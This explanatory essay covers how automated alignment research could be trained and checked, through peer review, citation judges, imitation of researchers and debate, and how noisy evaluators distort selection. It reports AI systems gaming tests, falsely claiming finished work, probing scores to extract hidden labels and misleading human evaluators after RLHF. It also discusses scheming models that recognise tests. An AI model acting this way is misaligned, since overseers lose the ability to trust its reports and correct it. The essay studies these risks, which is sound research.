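General-purpose models have similar limits when they review papers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, three of them gave accepted ICLR papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but their ratings didn't match the conference's decisions about how to present the accepted papers.

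### AI-written papers before real reviewers

A few teams have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. Sakana AI submitted three to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three, about unexpected obstacles to a training technique, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the team withdrew it as planned. According to *The AI Scientist-v2*, the other two, which were rejected, were about errors in training labels and about detecting pests.

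Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the bar was low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so about two of three ordinary submissions would have been accepted. The accepted paper reported a negative result, the kind of finding the workshop had asked for. When the team reviewed the papers themselves, they judged one good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

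Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. AI reviewers scored the rest, human experts read only the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. Most of these had human help, and *The Denario project* (2025) counts only five as fully AI-generated. The system it describes wrote one of the accepted papers.

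The company Intology made the strongest claim, announcing that its system Zochi had passed review for the main proceedings of a leading language-technology conference in 2025. Scientific American attributes this claim to the company and quotes Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, who expects AI-written papers to make things much worse for reviewers. The main ICLR conference no longer allows papers written entirely by AI, although Sui says conferences usually can't detect them reliably.

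Developers who want large numbers of real peer-review verdicts on AI-written papers probably won't get them from volunteer reviewers. Verdicts on human-written papers may also become less independent of AI. Konan and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially edited up to 17% of conference reviews. The more reviewers rely on a few AI models, the more a community verdict resembles an AI judge's, including its biases.

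### Why alignment is a hard case

Alignment has few papers to learn from. If each of the roughly 600 people who worked full-time on catastrophic risks in 2025 wrote two papers a year alone, they would produce about 1,200 papers, compared with the 2.1 million in Tong and colleagues' pool. The preprint categories that Tong and colleagues used to match papers don't include one for alignment, so their method could pair a paper on detecting scheming with one on making training cheaper. Many more people work on training than on scheming, so the paper on cheaper training would usually have more citations, and the judge would learn to rate it as better research. The trained judge still did better than the untrained one on 245 test pairs with closely related topics, but the training pairs were not matched as closely.

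Much alignment work first appears as online posts, which receive comments and votes instead of citations. The comments often contradict one another, and researchers sometimes disagree about whether a line of work is helpful or harmful.

Citations also take time to accumulate. Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years before counting them. Tong and colleagues' test used July 2026 counts for papers from 2025, but counts that early favour papers on topics that were already popular. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. Timing is a bigger problem for research on AI systems more capable than today's, because researchers will cite or ignore a proposed safeguard years before anyone can test it on such a system.

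In the short term, citations depend heavily on fashion. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly preferred a paper on a reinforcement-learning algorithm to one on generating training data. Its reasons included the topic, the publication date and "citation momentum". These are good reasons to expect more citations, but none concerns whether the paper's claims were true. A judge trained on the physics literature of 1880 would probably have favoured papers that assumed the aether, which physicists later abandoned.

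A citation doesn't imply agreement, since authors also cite work to criticise it. A careful report that a popular safety method fails may attract fewer citations than the method.

Adoption, the use of a method or tool by other teams, looks like a better signal in one respect, because a team that adopts a method has a reason to notice if it doesn't work. For example, EM Posterior made no clear difference in Anthropic's production training, so its reward for adoption would have been zero, regardless of its PGR on the chat data.

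But teams also adopt methods because they are cheap, easy to install or good for the product. For example, most teams would choose a deception test that runs in ten minutes on any model over a more accurate one that takes a week and needs access to the model's weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback became popular because it worked on tasks where people can judge the results, so its popularity isn't evidence that it would work on tasks too hard for people to judge. None of the studies above trained a model with adoption as the reward, so how well that would work is unknown.

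### A signal to start from

The most sensible reply to these objections is that community verdicts don't have to be the only signal. A developer could use them early, while a model still proposes experiments that any researcher would recognise as pointless, and later add signals that take more resources to obtain. The evidence fits this use fairly well. At ICLR's usual acceptance rate, Konan and colleagues' predictor was right on 82% of the papers it rejected and 47% of those it accepted. Since about two-thirds of submissions are rejected anyway, both figures are modest improvements on guessing, but the predictor is more useful for discarding bad papers than for finding good ones.

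Training a judge on one field also improves its accuracy in others to some extent. When Tong and colleagues trained the 30-billion-weight judge only on computer science, its accuracy across all fields rose from 69.7% to 76.4%. An alignment team could start with a judge trained on hundreds of thousands of citation pairs and then retrain it on a few thousand expert gradings of alignment plans, much as Ye and Benton retrained their cheap judge. The team's judge might need fewer gradings than an ordinary model, though none of these studies tested the combination.

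The order of the signals would matter because, as Ye and Benton found, over-optimisation was hard to reverse. The developer would have to stop using the citation reward before the model learned to write fashionable abstracts instead of good plans. Fresh expert ratings could help the developer decide when to stop.

The correction also works only where the experts see something that the citations don't reflect. In a field as small as alignment, the people who rate the plans are largely the people who write and cite the papers. They could correct the judge's bias towards popular machine-learning topics, which most of them don't share, but if the whole field is wrong about a problem, their ratings would repeat the error in the citations.

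## Imitating human researchers

A model trained on scores from experts, AI judges or predicted citations can learn to raise its score without doing better research. Imitation uses no such score, so it doesn't reward the model for fooling reviewers unless the researchers it copies fooled them too.

Imitation should also produce mistakes that people know how to find. A model that copies researchers should make the kinds of errors they make, such as skipping a control or reading too much into a noisy result, and reviewers have long experience with these. By contrast, a policy trained against a judge tends towards errors the judge misses. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues more generally that an agent that imitates aligned people well enough should itself be aligned. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) credits imitation with safety benefits for a similar reason,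 since the model only tries to produce what safe people would.

### What the loss rewards

Training by imitation lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the demonstration. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, apply it to a sequence of research decisions:

loss = −(sum over steps of the log of the probability that the model gave to the researcher's actual decision, given the earlier decisions)

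Suppose a researcher has trained a model to lie less, and it now lies half as often on a benchmark. The imitator gives a 50% chance that she will next test the model on new prompts, 30% that she will train it for longer, and 20% that she will check whether it recognises the benchmark as a test. She does the check, so the loss for this step is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If training raised that probability to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.51. These losses would be the same if her check turned out to be a waste of time. The loss depends only on the probability the imitator gave to her choice, so the quality of her decisions affects training only through the developer's choice of whom to copy.

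How much the model can learn about that choice depends on the record.

| Record | What the loss rewards | What the record usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Finished paper | Describing experiments in the order the paper presents them | Failed attempts and the real order of the work |
| Review discussion | Predicting reviewers' objections and the authors' replies | Most choices before submission |
| Code history | Predicting the next change to the method or experiments, including changes that the researchers later dropped | The reasons for a change, and often the result that prompted it |
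| Full record of decisions | Predicting each choice from the notes and results available at the time | Thoughts that nobody wrote down |

Even the fullest record of researchers' work may leave out a lot. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, demanding work may depend on intuition and planning that people's actions reveal poorly.

### Decisions recovered from code histories

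Few teams have trained a model on decisions that researchers recorded. Gong and colleagues at the University of Chicago did so using Git, which programmers use to save successive versions of their code. GPT-5.6 Sol read the saved changes of machine-learning projects in order, ignored routine ones such as formatting, and grouped the rest into research decisions. Each decision had to cite code that existed in the project. Of about 15,000 papers from the NeurIPS conference, 599 yielded a usable history, with 13,271 decisions in total.

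The researchers later abandoned or replaced almost a quarter of these decisions. In one project, they introduced a new version of a standard neural-network component, replaced it with another four days later, and replaced that one in November. They also tried training on noisy data and gave it up.

To test whether such histories contain more than papers do, Gong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the first one, two or three decisions from each of 134 other projects and asked it to predict the next. A judge gave each prediction up to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project as the researchers and up to 2 for taking the same kind of action. In some runs, the model first read guidance that Claude Opus 5 had distilled from 19 projects.

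| Guidance | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| From the final papers | 1.33 |
| From the histories, with each project's decisions shuffled | 1.35 |
| From the histories in their real order | 1.62 |

This is fairly good evidence that the order of decisions carries information that finished papers omit. However, part of the gain may come from knowing the dataset's format, because the guidance from the histories also described what entries tend to look like. For example, one rule is that a project with data but no way to score results will next define a scoring method.

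The training experiment used 375 examples from 125 projects. Imitation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 1.03 to 1.20, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 1.51. These scores are low, since the same judge gave an average of 2.39 to decisions that the team had asked Opus 5 to make only loosely related to the right one.

During imitation, the model's predictions of the researchers' text kept improving on new projects, but the judge's score stopped rising after the third pass through the data. The loss covers every token in a decision, so a model can lower it by matching the researchers' wording without making better decisions.

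The training examples also leave out the results of earlier decisions. In the case of the lying model, they would include the researcher's decision to run the benchmark but not the finding that the lies had halved. A high score means only that the model's proposal was similar to what people did next. Gong and colleagues used similarity because they regard measuring the value of an arbitrary research decision as an open problem.

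### Ideas extracted from papers

More experiments use published papers, which are far easier to collect. *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) built its training data from about 14,000 papers. For each one, a language model listed the five to seven earlier works that had shaped it, the gap they left, and criteria a successful idea should meet. GPT-5.4-mini used this to write a demonstration consisting of a proposal and the reasoning that led to it. Qwen3-8B then learned to produce the proposal from the earlier works alone.

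Training raised the share of criteria that Qwen3-8B's proposals satisfied from 10.9% to 21.7% on 924 newer papers. Reinforcement learning on the criteria, applied to the original model instead, raised it to 24.6%. Human experts preferred both trained versions' proposals to the untrained model's in more than 75% of comparisons.

The demonstrations are a model's reconstruction of how researchers might have reached an idea. Chen and colleagues asked authors whether the reconstructions matched what had happened, and 16 of the 20 who replied were satisfied. But the scoring criteria come from the published paper, so a proposal for a different good idea would score badly, even though the team acknowledges that the same earlier works could lead to several good ideas.

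*Graphs of Research* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on graphs of how papers cite and build on one another. The model's ideas beat GPT-4o's on 32 of 50 topics when both models had the same graph. In a blinded study with five human raters, the trained model won on only five of ten dimensions. Most of the gain came from imitation, and the graphs added a smaller improvement.

*DeepInnovator* (2026) comes closer to the back-and-forth of peer review. Its model learned to improve an idea in response to a comment, but the comments were generated for the purpose, and none of these experiments used real review discussions. After training on papers in mathematics, finance, statistics and computer science, the model also produced better ideas in law and biotechnology than its untrained version did.

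Imitating papers can also make a model worse. For *Idea2Plan*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on research plans extracted from conference papers, and the models' plans got worse, most of all on ethics and resources. Papers often don't mention computing time, so the trained models stopped mentioning it too. The researchers also suspect that the models learned to invent datasets and papers because the training plans named ones they had never encountered. Goel and colleagues' model also got worse when it imitated reference plans. A careful researcher would seldom invent a dataset, so a model that imitates researchers imperfectly can make mistakes that are unusual for humans.

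One difference is that *IdeaAnchor*'s demonstrations connected the proposal to material the model could see, which may explain its better result. Reconstructed reasoning isn't always useful, though. When Wen, Si and colleagues trained their outcome predictor on reasoning the model had written itself, it was only about 48% accurate, compared with 77% when they trained it on the outcomes alone.

### Only as good as its sources

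Papers omit failures, but imitation would be limited even with a complete record. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it copies.

Alignment has few experts to copy. If the field produced about 1,200 papers a year and 4% of them had a usable code history, as in Gong and colleagues' sample, there would be around 50 histories a year. An AI company could record far more by keeping its own researchers' notes and results.

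A developer could somewhat improve the best performance that imitation can reach by giving better researchers more weight in the loss. Suppose ten researchers faced the same situation, and eight tuned their method while two ran a control. A model that imitated them perfectly would run the control 20% of the time. If the two were the strongest researchers and each counted six times as much, it would run the control 12/(12 + 8), or 60%, of the time. Choosing the weights requires judging who is better, which has all the problems of ratings and citations. But the model can't game the weights, because they apply to work that people have already finished. None of these experiments tested this weighting, and it could at best bring the model up to the level of the strongest researchers in the data.

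Developers could also run many copies of a model for longer than any person could work. If one in ten of a researcher's ideas is useful, 20 independent ideas would have an 88% chance of including at least one useful one. Someone would still have to recognise it, and copies of one model are not independent. If the model fails to account for file names that can reveal a test, a thousand copies will probably fail in the same way.

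*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitation could go well beyond human ability, because a model learns from almost all written text rather than from one person. It could combine more knowledge than any individual has, act faster, use more tools and exchange information with its copies more quickly than people can talk. This answers the objection that imitation is capped at human ability, but the paper presents it as a danger. As an imitator surpasses the people it copies, their record of safe behaviour becomes weaker evidence about how it will behave.

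*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests another way past the ceiling, by having a model predict people instead of just copying them. Such a model could predict what an alignment team would write after ten more years of work. The prediction would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do. This approach also depends on the model predicting events unlike any in its data, and those predictions would be hard to check.

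### Training on automated researchers' logs

Wen and colleagues also propose training future automated researchers on the logs of earlier ones. Their agents recorded every setting that failed and every idea that unexpectedly didn't work, and human researchers could search these logs to avoid repeating failures. The logs would also contain the experimental results missing from Gong and colleagues' examples.

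Wen and colleagues did not test the proposal, but there is some evidence that such records are useful. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, models that could consult earlier experiments chose better ones to run next. With the same number of experiments, the best gain was 15.8% larger with records from the same environment and 11.6% larger with records from other environments. The closest training experiment is Cai and colleagues', in which smaller models improved by imitating GPT-5's attempts at machine-learning tasks. But they kept only the better runs, and much of the value of a complete log comes from its record of failures.

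Training on a whole log that contains those failures would teach a model to repeat them, because the loss makes every step in the log more likely. One solution is to show the model the failed attempt but apply the loss only to what came next. If an agent's training run collapsed and the agent then found the cause and fixed it, the model would learn from the diagnosis and the fix.

Some failures are harder to remove. Wen and colleagues' agents extracted hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, and a model trained on an unfiltered log would learn this trick. Agents without separate directions soon settled on similar ideas as a result, and a model trained on their logs might start out with even less variety. Because the model would be copying an AI, there would also be less reason to expect its mistakes to be the kind that people know how to find.

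### Why reinforcement learning usually follows

Developers often use imitation as the first stage of training, as in DR Tulu and *Scientist World*. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, and imitation makes good attempts common enough to reward.

The later stage then changes what the first one taught. In Mule and colleagues' experiment, for example, it weakened the reasoning the model had learned from good examples, because the reward depended mainly on naming the right winner.

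Gong and colleagues limit this drift with a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model. For each fragment of text, the penalty is r − ln r − 1, where r is the fragment's old probability divided by its new one. It is zero if the probability hasn't changed, 0.31 if the probability has halved and 0.19 if it has doubled. They multiply the penalty by 0.04, so a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

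Their reward was the judge's score for resembling the researcher's decision, which reintroduces the problem that imitation was meant to avoid. The score ignores specifics such as which dataset to add, so the policy could score well with vague proposals of the right general type. Opus 5, which hadn't supplied the rewards, also scored the trained model higher than the imitation-only version, but it used the same scoring rules, so it couldn't have detected a loss of detail.

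## The argument that none of these signals is good enough

Every signal described so far depends on human judgement. Experts rate plans and write criteria, reviewers accept papers, and a model trained by imitation copies what researchers chose to do. Even an automatic benchmark score depends on someone's decision that the benchmark is worth improving. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on some of the most important tasks in alignment research, people's judgement is wrong in a consistent direction, so training on it could produce research that is convincing but false. They include debate among the methods that may not be enough, although one of them, Geoffrey Irving, led the 2018 paper that proposed it as a way to supervise AI.

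### The plan and how it could fail

The argument is about a plan in which a developer first confirms that its current model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Many copies of this model then research how to align a slightly more capable successor. If they conclude that the successor is safe, the developer deploys it, and it helps study the next one. The research therefore has to produce an overall safety assessment, meaning a calibrated probability that the next model isn't scheming.

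Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns honest agents whose research appears to succeed. They set aside the case where the first model is scheming and sabotages the work. They also set aside the case where the research finds no solution, because the developer would at least know that it had failed.

1. Producing the safety assessment involves tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
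2. Agents trained on that judgement will make errors that human reviewers tend to miss.
3. Training removes the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers don't look.
4. Later work may expose these errors only after the developer has deployed a dangerous model.
5. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and no existing method reliably trains them to.

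Errors can become concentrated in this way even while the research improves. Suppose that 20 of 100 plans have an obvious flaw, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 20 have a subtle flaw, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers reject 20 plans and pass 80, including 20 flawed ones. Training on their verdicts then reduces the number of plans with the obvious flaw to 2 but doesn't change the number with the subtle flaw. Reviewers now pass 96 of 100 plans, and 18 of those are flawed, almost as many as before. The reviewers used to catch half of the flawed plans and now catch about one in six, though their skill hasn't changed. If the subtle flaw also made results look cleaner, training would make it more common.

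Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Language models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model being tested might recognise an agent-written test by its wording, which a human reviewer wouldn't think to check. Agents produce more work than people can review carefully, and their later arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow. Once agents design their own metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect all the work that optimises it.

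Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests as early signs of these errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will try to satisfy a check without doing the work. They are weaker evidence of errors that nobody notices, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

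### What a substitute measure says about alignment

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on two tasks where they expect human judgement to fail, one of which is using a substitute measure, such as an honesty test, to predict how a model will behave when the stakes are high.

Suppose an agent develops a training method that cuts a model's rate of lying on a benchmark from 10% to 1%. The method may have made the model more honest, or it may have taught the model to recognise the kind of question used in the benchmark. The code, controls and sample size could be faultless in either case. If reviewers prefer papers with a clear and important conclusion, training the agent on their judgements will favour the claim that the model became more honest, whether or not it did.

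As long as people still choose the metrics and write the safety assessments, they make the most important of these judgements themselves. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that apparently crisp tasks also involve judgement. An agent that audits a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build a scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript, and each choice can affect the larger conclusion.

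### Ten studies that share one assumption

The other task is combining evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies then find no signs of it. Each study would find nothing 90% of the time if the model weren't scheming and 45% of the time if it were, so each clean result halves the odds of scheming. If the ten studies are independent, they divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

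Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the model can't tell when it is being tested. If the assumption is false, a scheming model behaves well in every study, and its results look exactly like those of a safe model. If the assumption has an 80% chance of being true, ten clean results from a scheming model, compared with ten from a safe one, have a relative likelihood of

0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 = 0.201

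and the probability of scheming is 0.201/1.201, or 17%. The table gives the probability for different numbers of clean studies.

| Clean studies | Independent | Shared assumption, 80% likely to be true | Shared assumption, 98% likely to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% | 34% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 17% | 2% |

After ten studies, ninety more of the same kind would barely reduce the risk. Checking the assumption they all share would raise its probability from 80% to 98% and cut the risk from 17% to 2%. But most of the signals in the earlier sections score one piece of work at a time. They could reward ninety careful repetitions as highly as the first ten studies, and they would give no extra reward to an agent that noticed the shared assumption.

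These probabilities are invented, and a real body of research would have many overlapping assumptions, some of them unknown. Agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and researchers in a field share methods. The dependence between papers can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training to protect its goals, every paper that had ruled this out would be wrong at once.

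Basing the assessment on a few key papers might help, but then the developer has to trust whoever picks them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a tool from safety engineering that maps how the probability of each claim depends on the others. The network can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of.

### Are evaluators' errors random or systematic?

Much of the argument depends on whether people's errors are systematic, because collecting more ratings corrects only random errors.

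People's ratings are often inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in one human feedback dataset. It suggests having the same people rate items twice to identify unreliable ones, and varying the order of presentation to estimate how much order affects the ratings. Both checks detect errors that vary from one occasion to the next, but if all reviewers make the same mistake every time, the ratings will look reliable.

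A controlled experiment needs tasks whose correct answers the researchers know but the evaluators don't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used programming problems and questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They trained models with seven billion weights, small by today's standards, using three different rewards. For the reading questions, one reward model predicted people's verdicts on similar answers and another predicted chatbot users' preferences. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

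The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to the reading questions, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, reward from similar verdicts | Reading, reward from chatbot preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
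| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more accurate. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on them than on the untrained model's programs. When the team rewarded full correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

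In the first column, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed. If each evaluator independently had a 58.5% chance of being wrong on every question, a majority vote of five would be wrong about 66% of the time, so adding evaluators would make the verdict less accurate.

But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect, because they made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post about the critique, reports that Wen defended the set-up as realistic, but was not persuaded. In another posting of the critique, Chandna and colleagues still call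 it clearly true that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and add that this has happened in production systems.

The numbers in the table are therefore poor evidence of how strong the effect is under ordinary training. Even if they were right, they would show only that rushed people can be misled. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers could answer them correctly. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about tasks that careful experts also get wrong, where no better-informed group can supply the answers.

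*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a later experiment in which training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. This supports the idea that approval can rise while honesty falls, although misleading language is easier to notice than a hidden error in research. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern with a weak AI judge.

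### Debate, decomposition and critiques

If people's judgement is the weak point, better training for reviewers might improve it, as might the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert opinion. But Bowkis and colleagues think such measures probably won't be enough. The more ambitious proposals for scalable oversight have AI systems help people judge.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a judge picks a winner. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. If an agent argues for a model's safety in 200 steps and step 137 is faulty, a judge might never find the fault alone, but an opponent could point to it, and the judge would then have to assess only that step. Decomposition instead splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers. In the simplest of these approaches, an AI system lists the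 faults in a piece of work, and the judge checks whether they are real.

Several experiments in 2026 tested debate with AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined whether a weaker judge scored a stronger model's answers more accurately after a debate than after reading the answer alone or hearing only one side, and its conclusion favours debate. The paper also cites an earlier study of four kinds of oversight. Debate did best in that study when the methods were compared at the same gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

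*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model with rewards from a weaker AI judge, whose weights stayed fixed, and found that debate reduced reward hacking. Earlier work that trained models against each other decided the winner using known answers or the rules of a game, whereas a weak judge can in principle score any question. That is an important advantage for research, but the model may learn to exploit the judge.

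*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about AI judges. The two results on weak judges may be compatible, because a judge could be more accurate with a debate than without one and still rarely abandon a mistaken first opinion. But if debate works much better with human judges, developers would again have to pay for expert ratings, and the experts would have to read the debate as well as the plan. A developer might then use human-judged debates only to retrain a cheaper judge from time to time, much as Ye and Benton did with expert gradings.

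### Putting the answers back together

Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that these methods are useless. Their first objection is that some of the smaller questions still need judgement. For example, part of a safety assessment might be judging how well results from a model organism (a model deliberately trained to misbehave) apply to the next real model. Experts may disagree about this as much as about the whole assessment. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

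Their second objection is that the answers are probabilities and depend on one another. How much this matters depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose a safety argument needs five claims to be true, and a judge correctly gives each a 95% probability. The probability that all five are true is 77% if they are independent, and it can't be lower than 75% or higher than 95%, so a judge who assumed independence would not be very far wrong. Now suppose a developer has five safeguards, each with a 5% chance of failing, and a disaster happens only if all five fail. The probability of disaster is about 1 in 3 million if the failures are independent and 5% if they always happen together, so a judge could get all five probabilities right and still not know how likely a disaster is.

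Debate might help, because a debater who wants to win has a reason to point out that all ten clean studies rest on one assumption. But the judge would still have to decide how likely the assumption is to be true. In the example above, the risk is 17% if that probability is 80%, and 2% if it is 98%.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest some training signals and tests for this problem. In one proposal, an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies, and its score is how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People would then have less to check. However, the score rewards faithfulness to the original research, so if every paper relied on a false assumption, the best condensed version would probably rely on it too, although reviewers would have a better chance of noticing it there.

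Another proposal is to test oversight on tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't, so that researchers have correct answers to compare with. In a different test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with an AI system's help. This would show which kinds of error survive review, if the deliberate errors resemble accidental ones.

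### How the optimists reply

The most obvious reply is that human researchers also misjudge their measurements and treat related studies as independent. Bowkis and colleagues agree that such errors would arise whoever did the work, but they claim an agent's errors would be harder to find. If people working without agents would also produce an overconfident safety assessment, much of the argument counts against relying on any such assessment to deploy a far more capable model. Only the added difficulty of finding an agent's errors counts specifically against automation. How much harder they are to find is unknown, and none of the experiments above measured this on alignment research.

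In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike replies that his team's goal, a trustworthy model that matches its makers at alignment research, is much easier to reach than aligning superintelligence directly. He expects researchers to be able to understand a human-level system's work because alignment research is their own field. Where the model lacks taste, it could try many ideas, and the team could keep the interesting findings and have the model replicate them many times. He also says his team spends only a small fraction of its time on decisions based on taste.

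Replication protects against luck and careless work, but ten replications that share an assumption have the same problem as the ten studies in the table. A decision that takes little time can also matter a great deal. Cotton-Barratt says designing benchmarks and metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. Leike himself writes that current methods rely on people understanding what models do, and that once people can't, the work will feel like raising a score on a test nobody can look at or fully trust. His reply is strongest for the period before that, when systems are about as capable as the researchers who check them.

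Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, instead divides the field into empirical and conceptual research. He thinks much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, so he is optimistic about checking it, though he thinks this is harder than checking whether a score went up. He is more worried about conceptual research, where the main way to evaluate a claim is for people to think about it. But he expects automated empirical researchers to help here too, by doing a lot of work to test and improve the methods for supervising everything else.

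Bowkis and colleagues also want these methods tested on problems with known answers. They disagree with the optimists mainly about how much evidence a good result would provide that the methods also work on problems without known answers.

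## Choosing the best output with a noisy evaluator

Even if the optimists are right that experts can judge most alignment research and that their mistakes are mostly random, a developer would still have to decide how hard to optimise against an imperfect evaluator. Random mistakes matter because picking the highest-scoring of many outputs favours those that the evaluator happened to overrate.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decisions such as a company's choice between projects. In their simplest example, three projects are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen project falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85.

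The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, since a clearly better project is usually chosen on merit. But it falls more slowly than the 2006 paper reported, because the original figures came from a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. With true values one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22, although the best project is still chosen 73% of the time.

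### How much of a high score to believe

Let V be an output's true value, on a scale where outputs average 0 and have a variance of 1. The evaluator gives a score S = V + E, where the error E is unrelated to V, averages 0 and has a variance of s². If V and E both follow normal distributions, then

expected V given S = S × (covariance of V and S) / (variance of S) = S / (1 + s²)

The covariance of V and S is 1, because V has variance 1 and the error in S is uncorrelated with V. The variance of S is 1 + s². With s = 1, half of the variance in scores is noise, so an output that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average. The formula also applies to the highest-scoring output, as long as the other candidates' scores carry no information about its value.

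Suppose a developer scores 150 research plans and keeps the best. The highest of 150 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, and the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the winning plan's expected score is 2.65 × √(1 + s²). Dividing by 1 + s² gives the plan's expected value, 2.65/√(1 + s²).

| Error (s) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
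|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect evaluator) | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.96 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 5.92 | 1.18 |

As the evaluator gets noisier, the output it ranks best has a higher score but a lower true value. A developer who chose the evaluator whose top outputs scored highest would therefore choose the noisiest one.

In this model, more search always helps, though slowly. With s = 1, the plan the evaluator picks from 10 is worth 1.09, from 100 it is worth 1.77, and from 1,000 it is worth 2.29. A perfect evaluator would beat 2.29 with only 100 plans, so improving the evaluator is often a better use of money than a longer search.

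### When more search adds nothing

However, an error that is the same for every candidate doesn't affect the choice, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. It only makes the developer overestimate how good the winner is.

Errors do more harm when they are larger for unusual outputs. Suppose 140 of the 150 plans are familiar and ten are unusual, and the evaluator's error is 0.5 for the familiar plans and 3 for the unusual ones. The best familiar plan scores about 2.9 and has a true value of 2.35. The best unusual plan scores about 4.9, so it is usually chosen, but its true value is only 0.49. This is a problem for research because the most original ideas are also the hardest to judge.

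An evaluator's errors may also have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors, though rare, are far more common than in a normal distribution. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a superb output. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can score arbitrarily well while its outputs are hardly better than before, even if training penalises it for moving away from its starting point. If the errors have light tails and are unrelated to true value, optimisation can raise true value without limit.

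The effect of searching can be erratic. For example, suppose s = 1 as before, but one plan in 100 also contains something that causes the judge to add 10 points by mistake.

| Plans scored | Chance that at least one plan confuses the judge | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.99 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.09 |
| 150 | 78% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.06 |

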